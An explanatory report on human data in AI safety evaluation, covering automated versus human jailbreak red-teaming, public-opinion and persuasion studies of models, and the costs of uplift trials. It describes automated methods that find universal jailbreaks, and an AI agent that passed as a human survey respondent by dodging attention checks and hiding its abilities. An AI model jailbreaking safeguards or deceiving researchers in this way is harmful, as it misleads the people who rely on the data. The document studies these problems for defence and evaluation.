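An automated attacker is usually a model or search program that generates attacks, tests them and keeps improving the promising ones. It is hard to compare with human attackers by success rate alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that open contests attract many beginners, so the average participant is a poor stand-in for a skilled attacker. An automated system may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, at a very different cost per attempt. The money or working time spent to find each new weakness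 would be a better measure.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared human and automated red-teaming on the same challenges. Automation had the higher success rate on most of them, especially those that rewarded systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that called for creativity. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss effective but unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods with access to a model's internal workings find. People have also found strategies that work on many models and that automated methods don't naturally produce.

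The two also work well together. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that combines published attacks with ones it discovers itself. The best published attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. The discovered attacks succeeded less often, but adding them improved the overall result. The experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage version also used automated tools.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This weakens the argument that only people can find new flaws in strong safeguards, although people had to devise the method.

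People still decide what an automated attacker should look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 human and 190 automated exercises and found that their instructions varied widely. They then had one model carry out 22,500 attacks with the same method, changing only the instructions and the target. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between, and defining the harm in the instructions reduced the number of successes. Human red-teamers might respond differently, but a low success rate from an automated exercise could reflect its instructions as much as the safeguards.

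People also have to check whether the results are dangerous. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an attacker that can pursue goals it was not trained on. The paper scored the attacker's successes automatically, but it states that human judgement would have been better and that some of the goals would have required specialists.

Automation can take over repeat testing and a growing share of the search for new attacks, but it doesn't yet replace people. Cunningham and colleagues recommend adding regular human red-teaming because developers who rely only on synthetic tests may tune their safeguards to a narrow set of cases. OpenAI doubled its reward five months after UK AISI announced its automated method, which suggests it still expected people to find something worth paying for.

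### Recruitment, secrecy and strain

Few people seem able to defeat the strongest safeguards, so organisers try to keep those who can. Anthropic invited researchers from its previous programme to join a new one (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*), and OpenAI let applicants to its GPT-5.5 bounty join the ongoing programme without reapplying. The ten best participants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Inviting the same people back retains their skill, but they may keep trying similar approaches, so another thousand hours from them is probably less useful than the first.

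OpenAI selects applicants partly on their experience and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps effective attacks away from criminals, but it also makes results hard for outsiders to check. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues gave their full data to the British and American government institutes and published only 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. The 2025 contest also compromised by keeping seven models anonymous at the companies' request, so the public could see their success rates but not which company made each one.

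The work can also be distressing. Red-teamers read violent or abusive material and have to think up harmful requests themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites evidence that they face psychological difficulties similar to those of content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. It also notes that there is little research on red-teamers, so nobody knows how common such harm is among them.

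*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) proposes protections adapted from other professions, including more secure employment and routines for stepping out of the attacker's role after a session. Prize contests offer little security, since fewer than one in ten participants in the 2025 contest won any money. Automation could spare people from writing some of the harmful requests, but someone would still have to read the answers that an automated judge can't reliably assess.

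## Surveys and experiments with the public

Some safety questions need ordinary people, in large enough numbers to represent a population, rather than the unusual people who make the best red-teamers. Researchers survey panels of the public to compare a model's answers with what the population thinks, which shows whose views the model reflects when it answers millions of users. They also run experiments to measure how a model affects people, such as how far a conversation with it shifts their political opinions.

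### Scoring a model against a survey

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic method. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 Americans whom the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, recruits by post and surveys repeatedly. The researchers gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then treated these probabilities like the shares of a population choosing each answer.

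To compare a model with the public, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Number the answer options from 1 to $N$ in order, and let $F_M(k)$ and $F_H(k)$ be the shares of the model's answers and the people's answers that fall on option $k$ or below. The distance $W$ and the score $A$ for one question are

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_M(k) - F_H(k) \right| \qquad\qquad A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

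Scores range from 0, the worst possible, to 1, a perfect match. Suppose everyone in a survey picks "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option, "a fair amount", has a distance of 1 and scores 0.67, while one that always picks the last, "not at all", has a distance of 3 and scores 0. Simpler measures would count both models as equally wrong.

On most topics, the answers of the models of the time differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models trained on human feedback differed from the public even more, and their answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Over 99% of one such model's answers about Joe Biden expressed approval. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only slightly closer to that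 group's.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They compared one Anthropic model's answers with those of people in each country, using a distance measure that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of Russians gave.

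A high score is not always desirable, because a model that matches a population's opinions also matches its prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues therefore described OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and warned developers against simply maximising the score.

### When the survey is out of date

Suppose 60% of people in a survey answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model that puts 60% on yes scores 1. If public opinion then moves to 45% yes, the model is 15 points off and should score 0.85, but an evaluation that uses the old survey still gives it 1. A second model that puts 45% on yes, matching current opinion, would get only 0.85, so the evaluation would wrongly rank it below the first.

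Pew collected the answers in OpinionQA between April 2017 and July 2021. The questions on automation, including some about computer programs that make hiring decisions, date from May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. GlobalOpinionQA came out in June 2023, so all of its answers are more than three years old, and its World Values Survey questions come from a wave that began in 2017. Newer research doesn't always use much newer data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which appeared in November, uses the 2022 round of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

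Some answers have changed a lot in that time. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys regularly ask people in other countries for their opinion of the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 61% of Canadians had a favourable view in spring 2021, compared with 33% in spring 2026. The question has four answer options, from very favourable to very unfavourable. A model that matched the Canadian answers of 2021 exactly would score about 0.81 against those of 2026. The nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested scored between 0.66 and 0.82 against Americans of different political ideologies. On this question, then, survey data that is five years old can produce a mismatch as large as some that the researchers found worrying.

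Canada is an extreme case. In Israel, the favourable share has stayed between 77% and 87% in every survey since 2013. Opinion can also reverse. The favourable share in Canada was only 35% in summer 2020 and 63% in 2022, yet a survey from 2020 would describe Canadians in 2026 better than one from 2022. A survey's age therefore gives only a rough idea of whether its answers are stale, and researchers have to ask people again to be sure.

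### Asking the public how AI should behave

General opinion surveys rarely ask what a chatbot should say or refuse to say, so several projects have collected such views directly. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe their values and rate their conversations with 21 models. Both projects collected their data in a single round. Newer models have since replaced the ones PRISM's participants rated, though what the participants said about their values may be less outdated.

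The Collective Intelligence Project has since come closer to regular collection. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds of the project's Global Dialogues that year, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. On one question, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

The rounds are better suited to tracking world opinion than opinion in any one country. The Collective Intelligence Project reported that one round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country. Even if those 14 were a random sample, the margin of error for a country would be about 26 percentage points. For the whole sample, results from two rounds of 1,000 would have to differ by more than about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Surveying the same people each time would make real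 changes easier to detect, and the organisation planned to start such panels in 2026, along with a yearly index of public trust in AI. No results from either appear to have been published by early December.

The organisation also turns public input into tests for models. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. More than 70% agreed across political groups on what counts as bias. In India, paid workers helped write more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and made over 100,000 evaluations by hand.

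For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge specific answers. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result, but rejected or postponed other proposed changes.

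The 80% figure is an indirect measure of public support. The model that did the ranking had been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's even where the Model Spec was vague. Participants never saw the Model Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them whether they supported the final changes. Participants also had to read English, which excludes most of the world's population.

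OpenAI could reuse these rankings to test a revised Model Spec, because a model can rank the same responses again under the new rules. But older models wrote those responses, and people might feel differently about the kinds of answers newer models give. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies of around 1,000 people, and OpenAI described the 2025 exercise as a first iteration. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this work, but it does not appear to have published a later round.

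### Measuring persuasion

A survey can show that a model's opinions differ from the public's, but testing whether the model changes people's minds takes an experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to ten messages with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end.

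In the final experiment, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, the most of the leading models compared. GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5 points, Grok 3 by 9.1, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but their claims became less accurate.

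Each new release needs its own test because neither a model's name nor its size is a good guide to how persuasive it is. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed only in their later training, yet one was about 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from the trend across all models that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

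A new test also needs new participants, because people who have already taken part have heard arguments on the issue and may guess the purpose of a second experiment. The samples must be large when the models differ only slightly. Detecting a gap of 1.6 points, the predicted gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, takes nearly five times as many people as detecting the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

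Old conversations can still be of some use. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of them to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. Using its predictions to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because each model's possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The results don't show whether such a predictor could estimate the persuasiveness of a model released after the predictor's training data were collected.

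Moving a slider is also easier than acting on an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real UK petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they completed every step, and the conversations still had a sizeable effect.

### AI agents posing as participants

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their participants online, as most researchers do for experiments of this size. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI agent can complete online surveys while passing as a person. The agent kept a consistent identity, passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, and usually refused tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability.

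Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. These numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fake respondents who all support the other candidate are enough to reverse it. But an attacker would also need to get accounts on the panel and have them selected for the poll. Westwood thought panels recruited by post, like Pew's, were probably immune.

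*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which *PNAS* rejected, objected that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel. Companies such as Prolific check participants' identities and devices and monitor their behaviour across many studies. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do when given a survey but did not measure how many agents are on real panels.

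In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) later looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and found that some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them. Detecting AI therefore needs a human baseline too. They kept the five tests that worked best and counted anyone who failed at least one as possible AI.

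| Source of participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate does not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. People who paste in text or look up answers can also fail, so the higher rates are not direct counts of AI agents.

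A study funded by Prolific found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders check its detection tool. The participants also had good records on their platforms, which probably lowered the rates. Both studies found a far larger problem on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere.

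Real participants can also ask a chatbot for help. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. These records are better evidence than surveys that ask people whether they cheat, but they don't cover other chatbots.

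Opinion research is also affected, because 55% of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT to answer questions about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. Workers had little reason to stop, since researchers paid them in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided about payment.

How much this matters depends on the share of AI answers and on what they say. If a share $c$ of the answers comes from AI, the recorded result is

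$$r = (1-c)\,h + c\,a$$

where $h$ is the share of people who say yes and $a$ is the share of AI answers that say yes. In the earlier example, 45% of people now say yes and the model puts 60% on yes. If 20% of the respondents are agents that answer as the model does, the survey records 48%. The model then appears to be 12 points off instead of 15, because the evaluation is partly comparing it with itself. With only 1% of AI answers, the survey records 45.15%, which is close enough for almost any purpose. An exception is a close poll under deliberate attack. One percent of 1,600 people is 16, which is within Westwood's range if all of them push the same way.

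Agents may become more common in surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that they have been rare partly because they cost more to run than surveys pay, and that free, open agents are removing this protection. An expert who knew all of the tests used by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues built an agent that was never caught, but each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

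Better detection will probably have to rely on how participants fill in a survey, because their answers reveal too little. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), existing detectors did little better than chance at identifying surveys completed by agents. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers helped, but the improved method still ranked a human as more suspicious than an agent about one time in four. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues got much better results by also recording how people typed. They recommend changing the tests regularly so that agent builders can't prepare for them.

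### Simulated respondents

Some researchers deliberately use AI answers. They give a model a description of a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions to create a simulated panel. This is much cheaper than a survey and can work well. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites a study in which models reproduced people's answers about as accurately as the same people did two weeks later.

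How well a model simulates people's opinions depends on how much information it is given about each person. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that facts such as age, sex and income are often not enough, and that adding people's moral views and attitudes helps. But researchers then have to collect those views from real people, which reduces the savings from simulation.

A simulation can also predict individuals' answers well but misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a certain description say yes to a question. A model that answers yes for all of them is right about 60% of the individuals, but reports unanimous support. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reports the correct level of support, but is right about only 52% of the individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement* found that changing the instructions can improve one kind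 of accuracy and worsen the other. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* also warns that simulated answers can vary less than real ones.

Simulations are especially poor at tracking change, which they would have to do to replace fresh surveys. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated answers with a large Korean survey of media use. The share of people using short-form media rose from 69.6% in 2024 to 86.5% in 2025, but the simulation with Google's Gemini gave 17.1% for 2025. Its estimate for the use of generative AI, which had also risen sharply, was only about 5 points too high, so checking that question alone would have made the simulation look trustworthy.

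Other tests found the same weakness. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulated a yearly survey of staff who defend organisations against cyberattacks. Each model gave very consistent answers when asked repeatedly, but none followed the real changes from year to year, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), models predicted survey answers for an earlier and a later period. Where people's answers had clearly changed between the two, both predictions usually resembled the real answers from the same period.

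Simulated participants would be even harder to trust in a persuasion experiment. When Westwood gave the agent two versions of a well-known political science experiment, it correctly guessed the purpose 85% and 96% of the time. A simulated participant might therefore change its opinion because it recognises the experiment's purpose, and that change would not be evidence that a person would do the same.

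Simulations can still help researchers design surveys. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* used simulated answers to train a questionnaire that chooses the most informative next question for each person, and real people then supplied the answers. Researchers can also use simulations to find badly written questions before paying anyone to answer them.

Checking a simulated panel against an old survey shows only that the panel can reproduce old opinions, and the model may have seen the results during training. Checking whether it describes people today requires new answers from people, though a rough check needs fewer than a full survey. A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is usually enough to reveal a 15-point error. Reliably detecting a 3-point error takes well over 1,000 people, and a check that large is itself the full survey the simulation was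 supposed to replace. Each population also needs its own sample, so even a rough check in 70 countries would take about 7,000 people.

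## What human data cost and how long they stay useful

Researchers can pay people as little as a dollar each to answer a short online survey, so surveying 7,000 people is cheap. Most other human data cost far more because they come from experts or from people who must work in a laboratory.

METR's Luca Righetti (2026), a senior author of the Active Site trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million. For comparison, Righetti gives about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a large set of questions about biology research. The trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or roughly 22,600 hours in all. Each hour of participation therefore cost about $84, including the laboratory, materials and staff.

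Experts cost more than that in pay alone. METR's early 2025 advert, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered baseliners $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave METR's minimum rate as $50 in April 2026. By November, METR was offering $200 to $350, according to Kinniment and colleagues. That is at least double the basic rate of early 2025. The April figure is a minimum, so it is not comparable with the advertised rate.

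Longer tasks cost even more. METR's original suite of 170 tasks used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, according to the later version of its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At $100 an hour, that is about $250,000 before bonuses. In 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimated that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over $1 million. Those attempts would take at least 3,200 hours, more than the whole original suite.

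At METR's latest rates, 3,200 hours would cost between $640,000 and $1.1 million. But METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, and 286 of the 558 attempts at the original suite's longer tasks succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, getting two successes per task would cost between $1.2 million and $2.2 million. METR's newest suite has tasks of up to 200 hours, and a single attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000. These costs help explain why the newest suite had formal baselines for only three tasks.

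For red-teaming, the published figures are mostly prizes, which leave out the cost of staff, judging and running the models.

| Human data | Cost | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Righetti, 2026 |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | Righetti, 2026 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | Righetti, 2026 |
| Two attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours | Over $1 million (estimate) | METR researcher, 2026 |
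| One hour of a METR baseliner's time | $200 to $350 | Kinniment and colleagues, 2026 |
| Prizes in a month-long red-teaming contest | $171,800 | Gray Swan, 2025 |
| Rewards in a week-long jailbreak challenge | $55,000 | HackerOne, 2025 |

### Why testing several models together is cheaper

Before the Active Site trial began, the team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval, prepare a laboratory, recruit participants and block AI on the control group's devices. This work costs about the same whether participants use one model or five. Righetti says most of the trial's costs were fixed in this way, and that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

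The cost of adding a model to a trial depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Participants in Active Site's AI group could choose among several models, so adding one more cost very little, but the result applies to the whole set of models. Measuring how much each model helps requires a separate group for each, although all of these groups can share one control group.

Let $F$ be the fixed cost, $G$ the cost of running one group, and $k$ the number of models. Then

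$$C_{\text{together}} = F + (k+1)\,G \qquad\qquad C_{\text{separately}} = k\,(F + 2G)$$

Suppose, using an invented split, that $1.3 million of Active Site's $1.9 million was fixed and the two groups cost $0.3 million each. Testing three models in one trial would cost $2.5 million, or about $830,000 per model. Three separate trials would cost $5.7 million, or $1.9 million per model. Paying the fixed costs once saves $2.6 million, and sharing the control group saves another $0.6 million.

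The real saving would probably be smaller. A team that repeats a trial already has its tasks and procedures, so it would not pay all the fixed costs again. Laboratory costs also stay fixed only until the laboratory is full. Active Site already ran separate morning and afternoon sessions so that everyone had a workstation, and two more groups would have needed more space or a longer trial. Sharing a control group also means that an unusually good or bad one distorts the comparison with every model.

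Testing an additional model is much cheaper in software trials because they need no laboratory. In METR's November 2026 pilot, each participant worked for only eight hours with one of two models. The online essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing one more model on 50 tasks, each taking an engineer with AI about an hour, would cost about $10,000. It suggests that experts in fields such as AI research or cybersecurity might cost ten times as much.

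The $10,000 is based on a rate of $200 an hour and one attempt per task. The essay recommends two or three engineers per task for a better estimate, which would raise the cost to between $20,000 and $30,000. Even that would not include paying anyone to work without AI, so the unaided times would come from older data such as METR's, which the essay describes as already going out of date.

Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the design costs over many studies. Another suggested using the staggered releases that companies already plan. If a company gives a new model to some customers before others, researchers can compare the two groups at little extra cost, as long as the order doesn't depend on the customers' skill or motivation. This comparison could work well for measuring productivity but not for weapons-related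 tasks, which ordinary customers don't do.

### Cost per month of useful life

A cheap result that expires quickly can be worse value than an expensive one that lasts. A simple way to compare them is to divide the cost $C$ by the number of months $L$ for which the result still informs decisions:

$$M = \frac{C}{L}$$

The Active Site result cost about $317,000 per month of validity if it holds for six months, or about $158,000 if it holds for twelve. The lifetimes in this table are assumptions.

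| Human data | Useful for 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $133,000 a month | $67,000 | $33,000 |
| Active Site trial | $633,000 | $317,000 | $158,000 |
| LAB-Bench | $967,000 | $483,000 | $242,000 |

Comparing costs per month of usefulness is fairer to trials than comparing total costs. Developers can rerun a test on every new model, but Righetti points out that much of a test's value came from showing that models were worse than experts, and on most biology tests that stopped being true within months. Still, the virology test would cost as much per month as a trial that stays useful for a year only if it became useless after about two and a half months. Even a test that costs less per month can't replace a trial, because a written test can't show what people do with a model's answers.

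How long the virology test stays useful also depends on what it is used for. It came too late to rule out expert-level ability in the best models, but xAI was still citing the experts' score on it in 2026.

The Active Site results will also go out of date at different rates, and the finding about AI will probably be the first to do so. The trial's paper mentions specialised biology tools that make far fewer of the sequence errors that held the AI group back. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that if a study were repeated with the same people six months later, the world would probably have changed "in pretty meaningful ways".

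However, the forecasters surveyed alongside the trial expected a 2026 repeat to find little change. If they are right, the trial's results may stay useful for more than a year. The control group's completion rate should stay useful even longer, because it depends on how hard the laboratory work is for beginners. Righetti considers this rate one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed widely about it.

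Part of a result's useful life passes before publication. The last laboratory session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. If the result was useful for six months after the last session, that period ended four days after the paper's date. If it lasts twelve months, the public has it for about half of that time, so each month of public use costs about $317,000 instead of $158,000.

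### Longer tasks cost more than they add

METR's software tasks provide more direct evidence about useful life. The suite released in January 2026 was nearly saturated by February, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Lee estimated that adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would extend its life by at least a couple of years. If models' time horizon is $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, the number of months until it reaches the length of the longest task, $T$, is

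$$L = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 160 hours requires 3.7 doublings. That would take about 26 months at one doubling every seven months, which agrees with Lee's estimate, but only about 13 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured later. Both figures are probably too high, because METR's estimates become unreliable before a model's horizon reaches the longest tasks.

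Under the formula, tasks also become worse value as they get longer. Doubling the length of the longest task doubles the cost of each attempt but adds only one doubling time to the suite's life. At METR's latest rates, moving from 160 hours to 320 would raise the cost of one attempt from $32,000–$56,000 to $64,000–$112,000 and extend the suite's life by 3.6 months.

### Why time can matter more than money

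A larger budget could have paid for more participants in the Active Site trial, but it could not have made the cells they were culturing grow faster. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Active Site added two of them, but participants could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the trial provides very little evidence about either.

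According to Righetti, AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Even with the laboratory, staff and participants ready, a trial would take eight weeks, followed by the analysis. A company that wanted the result before releasing the model would have to delay the release.

Expert baselines have the same problem. A 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work, and hiring more people produces more baselines but doesn't produce them sooner. Lee doubted that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. Someone who kept their job and worked on the task ten hours a week would need 20 weeks, and at the latest measured pace, models' time horizons would more than double in that time.

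### Are skilled staff the main barrier?

Righetti argues that a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, limits the number of trials more than cost does. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Later trials should be quicker to prepare, but someone still has to both teach participants to use each new model and read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models gave bad advice.

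Righetti helped run the trial, and the post making this argument also advertises jobs at Active Site. But Paskov and colleagues found independent signs of a shortage. Ten of the 16 researchers they interviewed had worked on only one uplift study. When asked to suggest other researchers, interviewees often named people the team had already contacted.

The argument is more convincing for laboratory trials with novices than for studies of experts. Novices are fairly cheap, at $84 an hour with all costs included, and Active Site recruited 153 of them. Experts have well-paid alternatives, so pay affects who takes part. METR believes its pay cut affected who joined its second trial with developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students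 because lawyers' time was too expensive.

Money can also reduce a staff shortage by attracting people from fields such as clinical trials, but this works slowly because newcomers have to learn how to run these studies. Much of a team's experience is lost if it breaks up after one trial, which is a good reason to fund a permanent team instead of a series of separate projects.

### Trials every six months

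Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and perhaps more often later. Companies would keep using quick tests to decide on each release, and the trials would show what the test scores mean in practice. For example, if novices gain little from models that score 60% on a virology test, a similar score from the next model is less worrying. At Active Site's price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, although repeats should be cheaper.

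The proposal applies only where a company can largely reverse a release. If a trial later finds a model dangerous, a company that still controls it can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months at a higher level of risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The proposal fails if the company cannot withdraw the model, the possible harm is too great, or the next trial is too far away.

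Results could arrive about 11 months after a model's release. If trials started every six months, the next one would begin an average of three months after the release and run for two months. Analysis and publication could then take six months, as they did for Active Site. Running trials every three months would shorten the average wait by only a month and a half. Completing analysis and publication in one month would shorten it by five, so faster analysis should come first. Sharing early results privately with the company would also help.

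Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. This would avoid the wait for the next trial, but the groups could be very small. At Active Site's recruitment pace of 153 people every eight weeks, and with a new model every two weeks as in summer 2025, only about 38 people would join between releases. Half would be in the control group, leaving about 19 people with each model. That is far too few to detect a moderate effect, though researchers could pool the results for similar models.

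The METR researcher who estimated the cost of the 32-hour tasks doubts that uplift trials can replace test scores in decisions about the newest models. The researcher argues that the trials are informative but hard to organise and too slow for the pace of AI development. Righetti agrees that they are too slow to run for every release and does not propose doing so. Both think that existing tests alone no longer provide enough reassurance.

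The METR researcher and Righetti differ on whether tests can fill the gap between trials. The METR researcher expects that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Righetti's plan depends on test scores that still distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. If two models both score near the maximum, a trial of the first can't show whether the second is more dangerous. Someone would then have to keep making harder tests, which are also expensive and soon stop being useful.

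The METR researcher's objection is strongest for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A company cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a trial that ends after the release can't make that model safer. If the company still controls the model, it can respond to a late result by adding better safeguards, as long as they are ready. Righetti notes that the filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and urges companies to build such safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Otherwise a company would have to withdraw the model or leave it available without adequate safeguards while engineers built them.

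## Who pays for human data and on what terms

Three organisations paid for the Active Site trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists grants from Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation; and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Three of those four companies made the models the participants used.

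The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's ten-member advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. The Forum had described this board as independent in *Latest from the FMF* and said that it would decide whether and when to release the results. The funders' two seats did not give them control of the board, but their presence meant it was not fully independent. They had no authority over the design, and Active Site registered the trial's main outcome in advance and published its code, so a sponsor would have found it hard to distort the result. The trial did not produce an alarming result, so it is unknown what the board would have done with one.

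The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for SecureBio's work on the Virology Capabilities Test through the AI Safety Fund, which pools money from AI companies and philanthropists.

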